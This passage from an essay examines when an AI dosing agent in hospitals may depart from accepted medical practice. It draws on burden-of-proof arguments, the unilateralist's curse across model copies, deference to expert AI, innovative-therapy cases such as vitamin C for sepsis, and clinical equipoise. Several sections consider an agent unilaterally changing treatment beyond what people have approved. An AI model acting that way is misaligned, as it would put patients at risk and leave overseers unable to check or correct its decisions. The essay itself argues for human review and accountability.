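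These rulings are a poor guide to deciding in advance what an agent may do. A court decides after an injury whether to take money from a defendant, which is a good reason to make the claimant prove the case. A hospital that demands proof before its agent changes a dose takes no one's money, though some patients may miss out on a better treatment. Drug regulators also decide in advance, and they generally make the manufacturer prove that its drug works, much as Earl would make innovating doctors justify their choice.

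### Reasons to put the burden on the agent's side

One argument for making the agent's side prove its case is that accepted practice contains tested knowledge. Thousands of patients have taken the standard dose, and doctors would probably have noticed if it often did something terrible. But if the 70% figure already includes that experience, using it again to justify a higher burden of proof counts it twice. The argument is stronger when practice reflects something that the agent's figures omit. Doctors may have settled on the standard dose because higher ones damaged hearing ten years later, while the agent's records define success as recovery within a month. The agent's comparison would then leave out the harm that the standard dose was chosen to avoid.

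Practices also differ in how much people have learned from experience with them. An anesthetist sees within minutes whether a dose was too large, but a doctor who prescribes a drug to prevent strokes may never learn whether it prevented one. Long use is therefore good evidence for a practice in anesthesia but much weaker evidence for one in stroke prevention.

Another argument is that people cannot easily check an agent's reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) argues that AI systems lack the signs that help people recognize a failing expert, such as hesitation, self-doubt or reasoning that an outsider can follow. Their good record then encourages users to assume that they have considered everything. This argument fits an image classifier better than a current language-model agent, which can write out its reasons and say it is unsure. However, the written reasons may not be the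 ones that produced the choice.

An agent's opacity is a good reason to require evidence from the people who built or run it, since they can test it and a patient cannot. It is a weaker reason to demand an explanation of every departure. Lange cites work by Durán and Jongsma, who argue that trust in a medical algorithm depends on its reliability and doesn't necessarily require transparency. In the dosing case, the reason is also easy to inspect, because it is a record of 32 successes in 40 that anyone can check in the charts.

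A third worry is scale. A doctor who wrongly prefers the higher dose harms their own patients, but an agent in a hundred hospitals might treat 10,000 people. If the higher dose works 60% of the time, switching all of them causes 1,000 extra failures, and if it works 80% of the time, keeping all of them on the standard dose causes just as many. Scale multiplies both errors, so it alone does not favor either side. It does make a gradual start more valuable, because a hospital that watches the first few hundred patients can discover a ten-point drop before thousands more get the dose.

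The risk of irreversible harm seems to me the best of these arguments when the facts support it. An agent that keeps to the standard dose can still switch next month, but if it switches now and the higher dose destroys a patient's kidneys, the damage is permanent. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, since a patient may die if the standard dose fails. The argument therefore needs evidence that a bad departure would cause harm that is worse, or harder to repair, than the failures people already accept.

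The size of that difference determines how much proof makes sense. Let G be the benefit if the higher dose is better and L the loss if it is worse. An agent that weighs the two by their probabilities should depart when the probability p that the dose is better satisfies

p > L / (L + G)

If the loss L and the benefit G are equal, any p above 50% is enough to justify the departure. Demanding 95% means treating the loss as 19 times the benefit. That ratio may be right for a drug whose overdose kills and whose benefit is a slightly faster recovery. It is very hard to defend when the worst result on both doses is the same treatment failure.

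### Reasons to put it on the objectors

People often prefer an option merely because it is the current one, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. *The Reversal Test* (2006), a paper by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord mainly about whether to enhance human intelligence, proposes a way to detect this bias. If someone thinks that raising some quantity would be bad and that lowering it would also be bad, they are claiming that the present level is about the best available, and they should explain why. Without an explanation, there is reason to suspect bias.

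Doctors who oppose the higher dose would presumably oppose a lower one as well. They may have a good reason, such as early trials that compared five doses and found the best results in the middle. Or the standard dose may simply be what fits in one tablet. Bostrom and Ord accept several kinds of explanation, including the burden of changing and the risk of unknown effects, so the test does not show that the higher dose is better. Objectors only have to give a reason for keeping the standard dose, which is much easier than proving that the departure is worse.

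Their "double reversal" test is more thorough. If a change in patients' diet made them absorb less of the drug, doctors might raise the dose to compensate. If the diet then returned to normal, the raised dose would deliver more of the drug than patients had ever received before. Cutting the dose back would be consistent with preferring the old level, but if doctors would leave it alone, they had no good reason to refuse the higher level in the first place, apart from the trouble of changing.

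Neither version works for every departure. A dose can go up or down, but skipping a blood test or replacing surgery with a drug has no obvious opposite. In those cases one can still ask which option people would choose if both were new, though that is hard to imagine for someone who has used one of them for twenty years.

Objectors also tend to leave out the harm that waiting can do. Suppose the hospital treats 1,000 of these patients a year, and doctors keep giving 40 of them the higher dose. Collecting the other 110 records would take two years and nine months, during which about 2,640 patients would get the standard dose. If the higher dose is ten percentage points better, 264 of them who would have recovered on it would not. None would have grounds to complain about a standard dose, although a court might someday hold a hospital liable for not using an AI that would have chosen the better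 one.

If the doctors also stop giving the higher dose, the delay becomes permanent, because the hospital will never have more than 40 records and nobody will be able to prove that the higher dose is better. A hospital that puts the burden of proof on the agent's side therefore needs to offer some way of meeting it, such as a trial. Without one, the hospital appears to be asking for evidence but has in effect banned the departure.

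An accepted practice may lack the proof that people now ask of the alternative. In the McCulloch case, experts agreed that anti-inflammatory drugs were the standard treatment for an inflamed heart lining, and European guidelines and leading textbooks recommended them. Yet Hamblen and Burrows record that no randomized trial had shown that the drugs worked. Earl cites an estimate that rigorous testing would show about a third of standard medical practices to be useless or harmful.

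In the 1940s and early 1950s, many hospitals routinely gave premature babies generous amounts of oxygen. A large American trial in 1953 and 1954 confirmed that this was causing the disease that later blinded Martin Wilsher, and that some babies were losing their sight. Hospitals cut oxygen sharply, and researchers later concluded that some babies had died for lack of it. Hospitals had mistakenly adhered to the old practice for years, and part of their departure from it was probably also a mistake.

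I would therefore protect accepted practice more in some cases than in others. When the practice has a measured record and departing from it could do unusual or permanent harm, those who favor the departure should have to prove that it is an improvement. When neither option has been tested and their worst possible results are similar, there is little reason to require 95% confidence that the departure is better while requiring no evidence for the accepted practice.

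### Many agents and many copies

The case for holding agents back is stronger when any one of several can act alone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). For example, several scientists might each know how to make a dangerous virus and have to decide whether to publish. Each honestly estimates the benefits and harms, but some judge publishing too favorably. If publishing would be harmful, one such scientist is enough for it to happen. The most optimistic member therefore determines what the group does, even if everyone is careful and well-meaning.

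If 20 agents each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly favoring a harmful departure, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 agents, the chance is over 99%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position give more weight to what the others think. They might pool their evidence or vote, or each might demand a more favorable estimate before acting. If three of the 20 agents must agree before any of them acts, the chance of the harmful departure drops from 64% to under 8%. The rule also blocks some beneficial departures that are hard to recognize. If each agent has a 10% chance of recognizing one, it goes ahead 88% of the time when one agent is enough and 32% when three must agree.

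The unilateralist's curse applies only where one agent's act produces the result for everybody, as when an agent publishes a virus or changes a medication list that 20 agents share. If each of the 20 instead doses patients at a different hospital, one agent's mistake affects only that hospital. The expected damage from each agent's decision is then the same as if the other agents did not exist, and the other 19 hospitals provide a useful comparison.

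Copies of a single model are a different case because they share training and therefore mistakes. If 20 copies were identical and received the same information, they would all depart from the accepted practice or all follow it.

| | None departs | Exactly one departs | Two or more depart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 independent agents | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| 20 identical copies | 95% | 0% | 5% (all 20) |

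In both rows, an average of one agent in 20 acts wrongly. Identical copies are much safer for the shared medication list, because the chance of any wrong change is 5%, compared with 64% for independent agents. But if 20 hospitals use identical copies, there is a small chance that every hospital makes the same mistake at once, which leaves no comparison group. Voting offers no protection against this, because all the copies would vote for the same mistake.

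Real copies fall between the two rows. They see different patients and notes, and many models choose partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently. This randomness means the curse can affect even a single agent. If an agent reconsiders a patient's dose every hour, with an independent 5% chance each time of wrongly deciding to raise it, it has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 hours. An agent that has rejected a departure should therefore reconsider it only when it has new information.

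### Who answers for the agent's reasons

An agent can supply records and calculations, but it cannot lose a lawsuit, a license or money. Saying that "the agent bears the burden" therefore means that people must justify the departure. The agent also should not decide whether its own evidence is good enough, for the same reason that it should not rely on its own forecast of what experts would endorse.

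Employers are liable for their employees' negligence, so a health body may have to pay for a decision its doctor made. Martin Wilsher's family sued a health authority over its doctors' actions, and the McCullochs sued a health board over one cardiologist's decision. An AI agent is not an employee, so an injured patient will usually have to prove fault by the company that developed it, the hospital that deployed it or the professional who relied on it.

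The developer, the hospital and the doctor can each justify a different part of the departure. The developer can test the model at many hospitals and report how often its past departures turned out well. Only the hospital knows whether its 40 patients resembled the ones it treats now. A doctor at the bedside can notice that this patient is frailer than the chart suggests, but cannot check the model's training and should not have to answer for it. If the hospital doesn't specify who answers for each part, the doctor who clicked "approve" is likely to get the blame for all three.

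The professional also needs to hear about options that the agent rejected. Hamblen and Burrows describe a doctor who considers ten possible treatments and judges four of them reasonable. The doctor uses professional judgment to choose the four, but must then tell the patient about all of them, including their risks and advantages. If an agent reports only one of the ten, the doctor cannot give the patient this information. The agent's reasons should cover the dose it prefers, the standard dose, and any other reasonable choice.

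### Whether expert AI should replace other reasons

Suppose a dosing agent has a better record than the doctors who use it. When it recommends a departure, should a doctor accept the recommendation outright or weigh it with other reasons? Lange calls the first answer "AI preemptionism". It adapts the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's view about human authorities, that the judgment of someone who knows much better than you should replace your own reasons rather than be added to them.

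The main argument for requiring a person who overrules the agent to justify it is the agent's track record. Suppose an agent picks the better of two doses 90% of the time, a doctor does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, they will disagree in about 26, and the agent will be right in about 18 of those. A doctor who always follows the agent will be right 90% of the time, while one who sides with it in a random half of their disagreements will be right 85% of the time. Overruling the agent improves results only if the doctor can identify cases in which the agent is more likely to be wrong than right.

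Lange objects that even a superior authority can miss things that a less expert person knows. A doctor who sets aside all their own reasons has no way to notice the mistake, and an opaque system provides no reasons to replace them. Over time, such a doctor may lose the skill to check the agent. Lange raises this loss of skill as a worry but does not measure it, and a rule that tells doctors to keep thinking may not make them do so.

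Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, in which the agent's output is one strong reason among others. Users should normally defer to a system of proven reliability, but not if the question is outside the area where it was validated, there are signs of bias or repeated error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have relevant evidence that the system plausibly did not take into account. For example, a doctor may remember that the patient fainted on this drug last year, though nobody recorded it. The fact that doctors always give the standard dose would not count as such evidence, because the agent already has that information.

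In practice the two views differ less than they seem to. Preemptionism also applies only to a recognized authority within its own field, and Lange's user defers whenever none of the four exceptions holds. The views differ mainly in what the doctor does with private knowledge, and there the total evidence view is clearly better. The calculation above also supports that view, because remembering an unrecorded fainting fit is one way a doctor can identify cases in which the agent is wrong.

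The exception for disagreement among authorities matters most for departures. If accepted practice is what competent experts would endorse, then other authorities by definition disagree with a departure. The agent gets automatic deference only if someone has shown that it is more reliable than those authorities, which returns the burden of justification to the agent's side.

A good overall record may not show that an agent's departures are sound. An agent that recommends the usual dose 99 times in 100 will do as well as doctors on those 99, whether or not its one departure is right. In the insulin trial described earlier, physicians rejected only eight of the AI's recommendations, far too few to show who was right when they disagreed. To earn deference for its departures, an agent needs a record of past departures whose results have been compared with what accepted practice would have achieved.

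## Departing for a single case without a trial

The best evidence for a departure is a record of earlier departures, but whoever treats the first patient has no such record. When doctors give a patient an untested or nonstandard treatment as care rather than research, they call it innovative therapy or innovative practice. They have disagreed for decades about when this is acceptable. The same disagreement arises if the hospital's agent proposes the higher dose for one patient this afternoon without a trial.

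### Where practice ends and research begins

The debate usually starts from *The Belmont Report* (1979), which a national commission wrote for the US health department (now HHS). To decide which activities needed a review board's approval, the commission sorted them by purpose. Practice consists of interventions designed solely to help an individual patient, with a reasonable expectation of success. Research is designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to "generalizable knowledge", meaning conclusions that apply beyond the people studied.

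A doctor who gives one patient an unusual dose to help that patient is therefore practicing medicine, while a doctor who assigns two ordinary doses at random to learn which works better is doing research. The commission said that a significant departure from accepted practice is not in itself research. It added that radically new procedures should be formally researched at an early stage, and that medical practice committees should insist on this for major innovations.

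Critics object to the line between care and research for nearly opposite reasons. Agich, in *Ethics and innovation in medicine*, argues that the call for early research created a presumption that any innovation is suspect until a review board has approved a protocol for it. Darsaut and Raymond (2021), in *Ethical care requires pragmatic care research to guide medical practice under uncertainty*, argue that because the line depends on intentions, doctors can give almost any promising treatment as care, without review, as long as they don't try to draw conclusions from it. A doctor who carefully studies ten patients may therefore face more scrutiny than one who treats a hundred without trying to learn from the results.

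### Vitamin C for sepsis

In January 2016 Paul Marik, an intensive-care doctor in Norfolk, Virginia, was treating a 53-year-old woman who was dying of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Standard treatment had failed, and early research suggested that vitamin C might help, so Marik gave her large intravenous doses of it with a steroid, hydrocortisone. She recovered, and so did two more patients treated the same way. All three had seemed almost certain to die, according to *Hydrocortisone, Vitamin C, and Thiamine for the Treatment of Severe Sepsis* (Marik, Khangoora and colleagues, 2017). Partly because of those recoveries, the unit made vitamin C and hydrocortisone routine, and added thiamine (vitamin B1).

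Treating the first patient is fairly easy to defend because she had little to lose, but making the treatment routine after three recoveries is much harder. If each of the three patients had actually faced a 40% risk of death, there was a 22% chance that all of them would survive without vitamin C.

Marik and colleagues then compared 47 patients who received the combination with 47 the unit had treated in the previous seven months. Two randomized trials, VITAMINS and LOVIT, later tested the idea. *Unravelling the paradox of vitamin C research in sepsis* (Fujii, May and Lankadeva, 2025) describes VITAMINS, and *Intravenous Vitamin C in Adults with Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit* (Lamontagne, Masse and colleagues, 2022) reports LOVIT.

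| Study | Comparison | Patients | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norfolk | Combination against the unit's earlier patients | 94 | Hospital deaths 8.5% against 40.4% |
| VITAMINS | Combination against hydrocortisone alone, at random | 216 | No significant difference in hours free of blood-pressure drugs |
| LOVIT | Vitamin C against placebo, at random | 872 | Death or lasting organ dysfunction 44.5% against 38.5% |

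The Norfolk difference, 4 deaths against 19, is too large to attribute to chance. The two groups also had similar predicted mortality, about 40% by a standard severity score. But patients were not randomly assigned, so the groups could have differed in ways the score missed. Their treatment also differed in more than vitamin C, because every treated patient was supposed to get hydrocortisone and only 28 of the 47 earlier patients had. In 2022, news outlets reported allegations that the data might be fraudulent. According to Critical Care Reviews' *Vitamin C a love story*, Marik and colleagues contested the allegations, and the journal has neither retracted the paper nor issued an expression of concern.

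The trials all but rule out an effect like the one in Norfolk, where the death rate was 79% lower with the combination. By day 28 of LOVIT, 35.4% of the vitamin C group and 31.6% of the placebo group had died, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% relative reduction in deaths to a 40% increase. LOVIT used vitamin C alone and at a higher dose (about 15 grams a day for a 75-kilogram person, compared with 6 grams in Norfolk), but VITAMINS used the same combination and dose as Norfolk.

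It is less clear whether vitamin C does harm. Fujii and colleagues note that LOVIT's main difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for patients' characteristics. *Vitamin C for sepsis*, a review, cites a reanalysis that put the probability of harm at 99%. Another review, *Intravenous Vitamin C in Severe Sepsis*, describes mixed results, including a pooled analysis of eight trials in which high doses reduced short-term deaths in sepsis but not in septic shock. Australian researchers are now planning trials of a much larger dose in a less acidic form.

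Marik and colleagues had written that their dose of vitamin C had no reported complications, but high doses can make blood sugar read falsely high, which is dangerous if staff respond with insulin. *High-dose vitamin-C induced prolonged factitious hyperglycemia in a peritoneal dialysis patient* cites earlier reports of such false readings and of harm from low blood sugar after treatment, including at least one death. It also describes a patient in the LOVIT trial who had a falsely high reading, received insulin and fell into a hypoglycemic coma. The trial's organizers then changed the protocol.

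Other hospitals had started using the combination without waiting for any of this. *Use of Hydrocortisone, Ascorbic Acid, and Thiamine in Adults with Septic Shock* (Vail, Wunsch and colleagues, 2020) examined records from 379 US hospitals. The share of septic-shock patients who received the combination rose from 0.03% before the Norfolk paper's publication to 2.65% about a year and a half after it.

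### Stents

Earl calls the widespread adoption of a useless or harmful treatment "runaway diffusion". His main example, much larger than vitamin C, is stents, small tubes that hold an artery open. Doctors began to put them into patients with stable coronary disease in the 1980s, as innovative practice. In the early 1990s, studies compared stents with other procedures, and doctors took the results as proof that stents worked, though few asked whether these patients needed a procedure at all.

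The COURAGE trial (2007) addressed that question by randomly assigning 2,287 patients to drugs and lifestyle changes, with or without a procedure to open the artery, usually with a stent. Over a median of 4.6 years, 19.0% of those who had the procedure died or had a heart attack, against 18.5% of those who did not. By then stents had been a first choice for years, and doctors were slow to give them up.

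Earl also cites a 2018 trial in which stents relieved chest pain no better than a sham procedure. But in a 2023 trial, ORBITA-2, patients stopped their angina drugs first, and stents then relieved their pain better than a sham. Stents therefore help some people with stable disease, though not in the way many patients and doctors had assumed.

### Whether to confine untested treatment to trials

The physicians Vinay Prasad and Adam Cifu would keep nearly all untested treatment inside clinical trials, with exceptions for patients whose condition is exceedingly rare or dire. They estimate that 55% of standard practices are beneficial and 35% are useless or harmful, which is the source of Earl's figure of about a third. If new ideas follow the same pattern, more than a third will fail. Prasad and Cifu conclude that a doctor who tries a new idea outside a trial violates the duty to do no harm.

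Their estimate may even be too high for new ideas, because standard practices have at least survived some use. According to a figure Earl cites, only 10 to 15% of clinical trials of new drugs show a benefit.

Earl's main reply is that a failure rate does not show whether innovation does more harm than good. An ineffective HIV test that spreads alongside an effective baldness treatment is far worse than the reverse, though each pair contains one failure. Similarly, suppose a new dose has a 55% chance of raising the success rate by ten percentage points and a 35% chance of lowering it by ten. On average, it raises the rate by two points. If the possible loss is 20 points instead, the dose lowers the rate by 1.5 points on average, even though the chance of a loss is still 35%.

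Earl also argues that the duty to avoid harm cannot always outrank the duty to help, or doctors could never prescribe anything with serious risks. Competent patients who understand the uncertainty also have a claim to choose for themselves. Both are good arguments against a near-total ban, but the Norfolk case weakens them a little, because neither the doctors nor their patients could have judged the odds accurately from what they had seen.

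Darsaut and Raymond would let doctors offer an unvalidated treatment only within a "care trial", a randomized trial built into ordinary treatment. The trial is open to all suitable patients and adds no tests or costs. Each patient has an even chance of getting the new treatment or validated care. Darsaut and Raymond call this a "hemi-prescription" and say it protects the patient being treated, whatever doctors later learn from the trial.

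That claim is hard to accept for a single patient. The patient does better to get whichever treatment the evidence favors, new or old, taking all harms into account. Random assignment is as good only when the two treatments look equal. It is more useful when doctors are overconfident, because it limits their mistake to half the patients and then exposes it. It would have helped a great deal with vitamin C and stents.

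Wendler, Anjum and Williamson, in *Innovative treatment as a precursor to clinical research* (2021), accept that trials should come first by default but make an exception when nobody yet knows how to deliver a treatment. A trial has to fix the dose and schedule, and if the researchers guess wrong, they may reject something that would have worked. Earl gives the example of the arterial switch, an operation for babies born with the heart's two main arteries reversed. For decades its results were worse than those of the alternatives, but it eventually became the standard. Even the 1948 trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, often regarded as the start of modern randomized trials, followed a review of 92 patients whom doctors had already treated with the drug for other forms of the disease.

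Wendler and colleagues' own example is cryptococcal meningoencephalitis, a fungal infection of the brain and its lining that kills an estimated 30 to 50% of patients. Doctors suspected that inflammation was causing some of the damage and that steroids might help, but did not know the right dose or timing for otherwise healthy people. Their first patients took moderate daily doses and improved only modestly over a month, and several then got worse. The doctors changed the regimen in stages, ending with one gram of intravenous methylprednisolone a day for a week, followed by slowly reduced doses of an oral steroid, plus an antifungal drug. Fifteen patients who had been deteriorating on standard treatment for a median of six weeks improved quickly on this regimen.

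After six weeks of decline, it is less likely that all 15 patients were about to recover anyway. But the series had no comparison group, and patients whom doctors choose when they are sickest tend to look better later whatever the treatment. Wendler and colleagues claim only that the regimen is now specific enough to test, which seems right.

The exception does not cover the higher dose in the fictional hospital, because doctors have already given it to 40 patients and know how much to give and when. An agent that proposed to vary the dose hour by hour, in a pattern no doctor had tried, would have a better case for gaining some experience with it before a trial.

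Earl would allow more than this if the clinician first justifies two departures to reviewers, a procedure he calls "dual-deviation review". The first departure is from the idealized expert-consensus standard, the usual subject of such reviews. The second is from what he calls the research standard, the duty to improve medicine by studying what one does. Acceptable reasons for treating outside a study include a condition too rare to study, a technique that is still changing, a patient who does not qualify for the existing trial, and a lack of money or collaborators. Reviewers could approve treatment for the first few patients and then reassess it in light of the results.

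Some of these reasons are weaker than others. Reviewers can check whether a patient is ineligible for a trial, but almost any clinic could cite a shortage of money, including one that profits from selling the treatment. Earl accepts that the full guidelines still need to be worked out. It would be sensible for them to require the clinician to name the result that would end the departure, since reviewers could have asked Marik for that after the third patient.

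### Safeguards and their limits

Prior review by independent colleagues can catch a doctor who has misread the evidence, but only if the reviewers can refuse a powerful colleague. Agich, in *Knowing One's Way Around*, recalls the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini, who transplanted tissue-engineered windpipes into eight patients. Seven died, and several institutions failed to oversee a man they regarded as a star. A patient may also die before the review is finished. An emergency exception lets the doctor treat first, though it works better if someone reviews the decision before the next similar patient arrives.

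Doctors should also disclose any financial interest in the treatment and tell patients that it is innovative, since patients may otherwise assume they are getting standard care. But desperate patients may take "innovative" to mean "better", and doctors can't tell them about risks that nobody has measured. Consent gives patients a real choice about whether to take the risk, but it doesn't make the treatment safer or more likely to work.

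Recording results is probably necessary, because registries let doctors pool cases that would teach them little one at a time. But Earl warns that publishing early results can speed up adoption, and the spread of the vitamin C combination supports this. Hospitals should record every case, including failures, and say plainly when the results cannot support wider use.

The crudest safeguard is a cap on the number of patients. Several US and Canadian institutions let a clinician treat three to ten people before moving to formal research, although some lift the cap if the hospital adopts the treatment as its local standard. Earl objects that no single number suits every treatment. A cap of three might have stopped the meningoencephalitis series while doctors were still using the inadequate dose. A cap also stops doctors from offering what may be the best option to later patients who cannot join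 the trial.

Caps limit damage better than they produce knowledge. If a treatment seriously harms one patient in 50, there is an 82% chance that a group of ten will include no one who is seriously harmed. A few successes are nearly as uninformative. Even on a standard dose that works for 70% of patients, there is a 34% chance that three patients in a row will do well. Three good results give a reviewer a reason to allow a trial, but very little reason to allow routine use.

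### Where the law drew the line

English courts have found one kind of untested departure negligent and approved another. In *Hepworth v Kerr* (1995, *Medical Law Reports*), an anesthetist lowered a patient's blood pressure to a very low level so that the surgeon could work with little bleeding, and the patient suffered a spinal injury. The judge found the anesthetist negligent because he had used the technique on about 1,500 people without properly validating it. Safer ways of managing the operation existed, so the technique exposed the patient to a large risk for a modest convenience.

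Jonathan Simms, 18, and a girl of 16 had variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease linked to infected beef, and neither could consent to treatment. Their parents wanted doctors to infuse pentosan polysulphate, a drug untested for this use in people, directly into their brains. There was no comparable alternative. In *Simms v An NHS Trust* (2002), the High Court ruled that the treatment would be lawful because it was in each patient's best interests. According to the headnote in 4PB's *Simms v Simms and another*, the judge added that if doctors waited for full compliance with the *Bolam* test, "no innovative work in medicine would ever be attempted". Simms lived until 2011, far longer than most people with the disease, though one case cannot show that the drug was the reason.

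These two decisions are reasonably consistent. The worse the patient's prospects under accepted practice, the more uncertainty a court will tolerate. On that reasoning, an agent would struggle to justify a dangerous new dose for patients whose standard dose works seven times in ten.

The advertising executive Lord Saatchi thought English law still frightened doctors away from innovation. After his wife died of cancer, he proposed a bill to protect doctors from negligence claims if they consulted qualified colleagues and departed from accepted treatments responsibly. Opponents replied that the law already protected responsible innovation and that the bill would mainly protect reckless doctors. Parliament passed the Access to Medical Treatments (Innovation) Act 2016 without the negligence clauses. The Act lets the government set up a database of innovative treatments and leaves the *Bolam*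 test as it was.

The US Congress gave innovators much more freedom. Under the Right to Try Act of 2018, a patient with a life-threatening illness who has exhausted approved treatments and cannot join a trial may receive an unapproved drug. The drug must have completed a phase 1 trial, which mainly tests safety in a small group, and must still be in development. Neither the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nor a review board has to approve the individual use. Doctors and manufacturers are immune from most lawsuits over it unless they were grossly negligent, reckless or worse. Manufacturers do not have to supply the drug.

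Agich reports an argument by Chapman and colleagues that right-to-try treatment fails Earl's test because no third party reviews it, while the FDA's older expanded-access program passes. Outside review matters most for patients with few options, who are easy to exploit. Even the Right to Try Act would not help the hospital's agent, because it covers unapproved drugs for gravely ill patients rather than unusual doses of a drug that usually works.

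The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of ethics and not a law, comes closest to Earl's position. Its 2024 version allows an unproven intervention for an individual when approved options are inadequate and the patient cannot join a trial. The doctor must first seek expert advice, weigh the risks and obtain consent. Afterward, the intervention should be studied in research, and doctors must record and share data where appropriate. They must not use individual treatment to avoid the protections for research participants.

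### When the innovator is software

A doctor can make an exception for one patient and never repeat it, but an agent that would give this patient the higher dose will usually give it to everyone with a similar chart, because its policy has changed. A request to depart "just this once" is therefore a request to adopt a rule, and reviewers should ask how many patients that rule would cover.

An agent that treats 10,000 of these patients a year would reach a cap of ten patients on the higher dose in about nine hours. If doctors need a month to see whether a patient has recovered, all ten would have received the dose long before anyone knew how the first had done. If each of 100 hospitals applied its own cap, 1,000 patients could receive the higher dose. If that dose worked only 60% of the time, there would be 100 extra failures despite the caps.

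A better cap would limit the number of patients whose results are still unknown, counted across all copies of the agent. If the cap were ten and each result took a month, the hospitals would collect the 110 further records from the earlier calculation in 11 months instead of two years and nine months.

Software also removes the unplanned protection that comes from thousands of doctors deciding separately. Largely because of those separate decisions, more than 97% of septic-shock patients in Vail and colleagues' final quarter, a year and a half after the Norfolk paper, still did not receive the combination. An update to a shared agent could change the treatment at every hospital overnight. Another update could reverse the change just as quickly, which is an advantage over the slow retreat from stents, but only if someone is watching the results closely enough to know that a reversal is needed.

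The distinction between practice and research is also harder to apply to an agent. Wendler and colleagues associate care with accepting whichever patients arrive and tailoring treatment to each, and research with following a fixed protocol to test a hypothesis about patients in general. An agent may accept everyone who arrives but apply one rule to all of them, then send the results to its developer, who uses them to improve the next version. If the developer designed that process to learn something that applies to future patients, it contains an element of research, and under the Belmont Report the whole activity needs review.

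The excuses Earl gives for avoiding research are also less convincing for software. A condition too rare to study at one hospital may be common enough to study across a hundred. The other sites where the agent runs could collaborate on the study, and the agent already records much of the data it would need. Earl also appeals to the clinician's autonomy, meaning the respect owed to a doctor who is trying to carry out a moral duty, but this has no obvious counterpart for a program. The patient still has a claim to choose, and there is still a case for helping someone whose illness fits no protocol.

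For that patient, an agent can usefully suggest something no guideline contains, and a doctor can decide with the patient whether to try it. But the hospital can run a trial of the higher dose, because it knows exactly what it would give, suitable patients arrive every day, and the question is whether the dose works better for the whole group.

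## Testing a departure in a trial

In a trial of the higher dose, each patient would get one of two doses at random. That seems to conflict with a doctor's duty to give every patient the best care available, because a doctor who already prefers the higher dose would be leaving half of the patients on the one that looks worse.

The legal philosopher Charles Fried took up this problem in *Medical Experimentation* (1974). In a passage that Darsaut and Raymond quote, he worried that random assignment was an "abdication of professional judgment in the interests of the experiment". His answer was equipoise, in which the doctor is genuinely uncertain which treatment is better. A doctor in equipoise gives up nothing by letting chance decide, because neither assignment looks worse for the patient. Schwab (2004) says in *Determining Research through Underdetermined Treatment* that such cases come up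 every day, because the evidence often doesn't single out one treatment as the best.

### From the doctor's uncertainty to the profession's

The balance that Fried's version requires disappears almost at once. Suppose a doctor knows the standard dose works in 70% of cases and thinks the higher dose is equally likely to have a success rate of 60% or 80%. If the first patient on the higher dose does well, the probability that it is the better dose rises to 57%. If the patient does badly, it falls to 33%. Either way, the doctor now favors one dose and would have to stop the trial after one patient.

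Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, called this state "theoretical equipoise" and thought that hardly any trial could satisfy it. People propose a trial because the new treatment looks promising, so many investigators have a preference before they enroll anyone. A hunch, or a graph that makes a small difference look large, is enough to create one. Freedman cites a breast cancer trial that closed for lack of patients, largely because the doctors who were supposed to enroll them already favored one treatment.

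Some people had suggested hiding the results from the doctors and showing them only to an independent committee. Freedman thought such committees helped keep a trial free of bias but did not solve the ethical problem. He argued that a doctor who agrees not to look at relevant evidence is like one who never calls the laboratory for a patient's test results.

Freedman instead proposed "clinical equipoise," under which a trial may start if experts disagree about which treatment is better, or soon will, and if its design makes it reasonable to expect that the results will resolve the disagreement. The investigators may strongly prefer one treatment as long as they recognize that competent colleagues prefer the other. He reasoned that society licenses doctors for knowledge that the profession has checked, so a private preference has no special authority. The doctor should still tell the patient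 about the disagreement and about any decided preference the doctor has.

On this view, an agent's confidence neither permits it to depart from accepted practice nor rules out a trial. The 40 records gave a probability of about 91% that the higher dose is better. A doctor who accepted that figure and followed Fried would no longer be in equipoise. But clinical equipoise continues if competent doctors who have seen the same records still disagree. They might well disagree, because nobody has established how the hospital's doctors chose those 40 patients.

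### Whether an AI's dissent counts

Suppose no doctor had considered the higher dose until the agent proposed it. Freedman's definition includes disagreement that is about to arise, because otherwise nobody could test a new idea. If the agent's developer shows the data to competent doctors and they disagree about it, clinical equipoise exists, and it shouldn't matter that a program noticed the pattern first.

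The agent itself is harder to accept as one side of the disagreement. If it counted, a company that wanted a trial could create equipoise by releasing a model that favored its product. Twenty copies of that model would not amount to twenty experts either. Freedman held that testing a treatment with no expert support is unethical, even under political pressure. His example was Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy. Under this rule, patients must wait if the agent is right but every expert dismisses its finding. A hospital can shorten this wait by having experts review the agent's evidence promptly and record their reasons.

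An agent's dissent might also end equipoise. Suppose doctors are divided over the two doses, but the agent strongly favors one and has correctly predicted the results of 45 of the last 50 trials. Freedman thought equipoise ends when no open-minded clinician who knew the results would still favor the losing treatment, and an open-minded clinician should take a forecast with that record seriously. But the 50 trials may have involved familiar kinds of treatment, in which case the record is weak evidence about an unusual one. Canceling trials because the agent is confident would also remove the best way to find out whether it is overconfident.

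Equipoise can also end without anyone having learned anything new, if a hundred doctors consult the same model and adopt its answer. A review board that wants to know whether experts disagree should therefore ask what they thought before they saw the agent's recommendation.

### Disagreement as a reason to randomize

*Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation* (London, 2018) explains why expert disagreement makes random assignment fair. In ordinary practice, a patient may happen to see a doctor who favors the standard dose or an equally competent one who favors the higher dose. If it is acceptable for the patient to get either dose this way, it is also acceptable to choose the dose at random, with any odds. The patient still gets a treatment that some informed group of experts would recommend.

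The same argument rules out some trials. London holds that if no informed expert would give a patient a certain dose, it is wrong to give the patient even a small chance of receiving it. An agent's designers therefore can't justify an unacceptable dose by having the agent choose it for only one patient in a hundred. The test also applies to each patient individually. Experts may disagree about the higher dose for most people but agree that it would be dangerous for someone with failing kidneys, and that person should not be in the trial.

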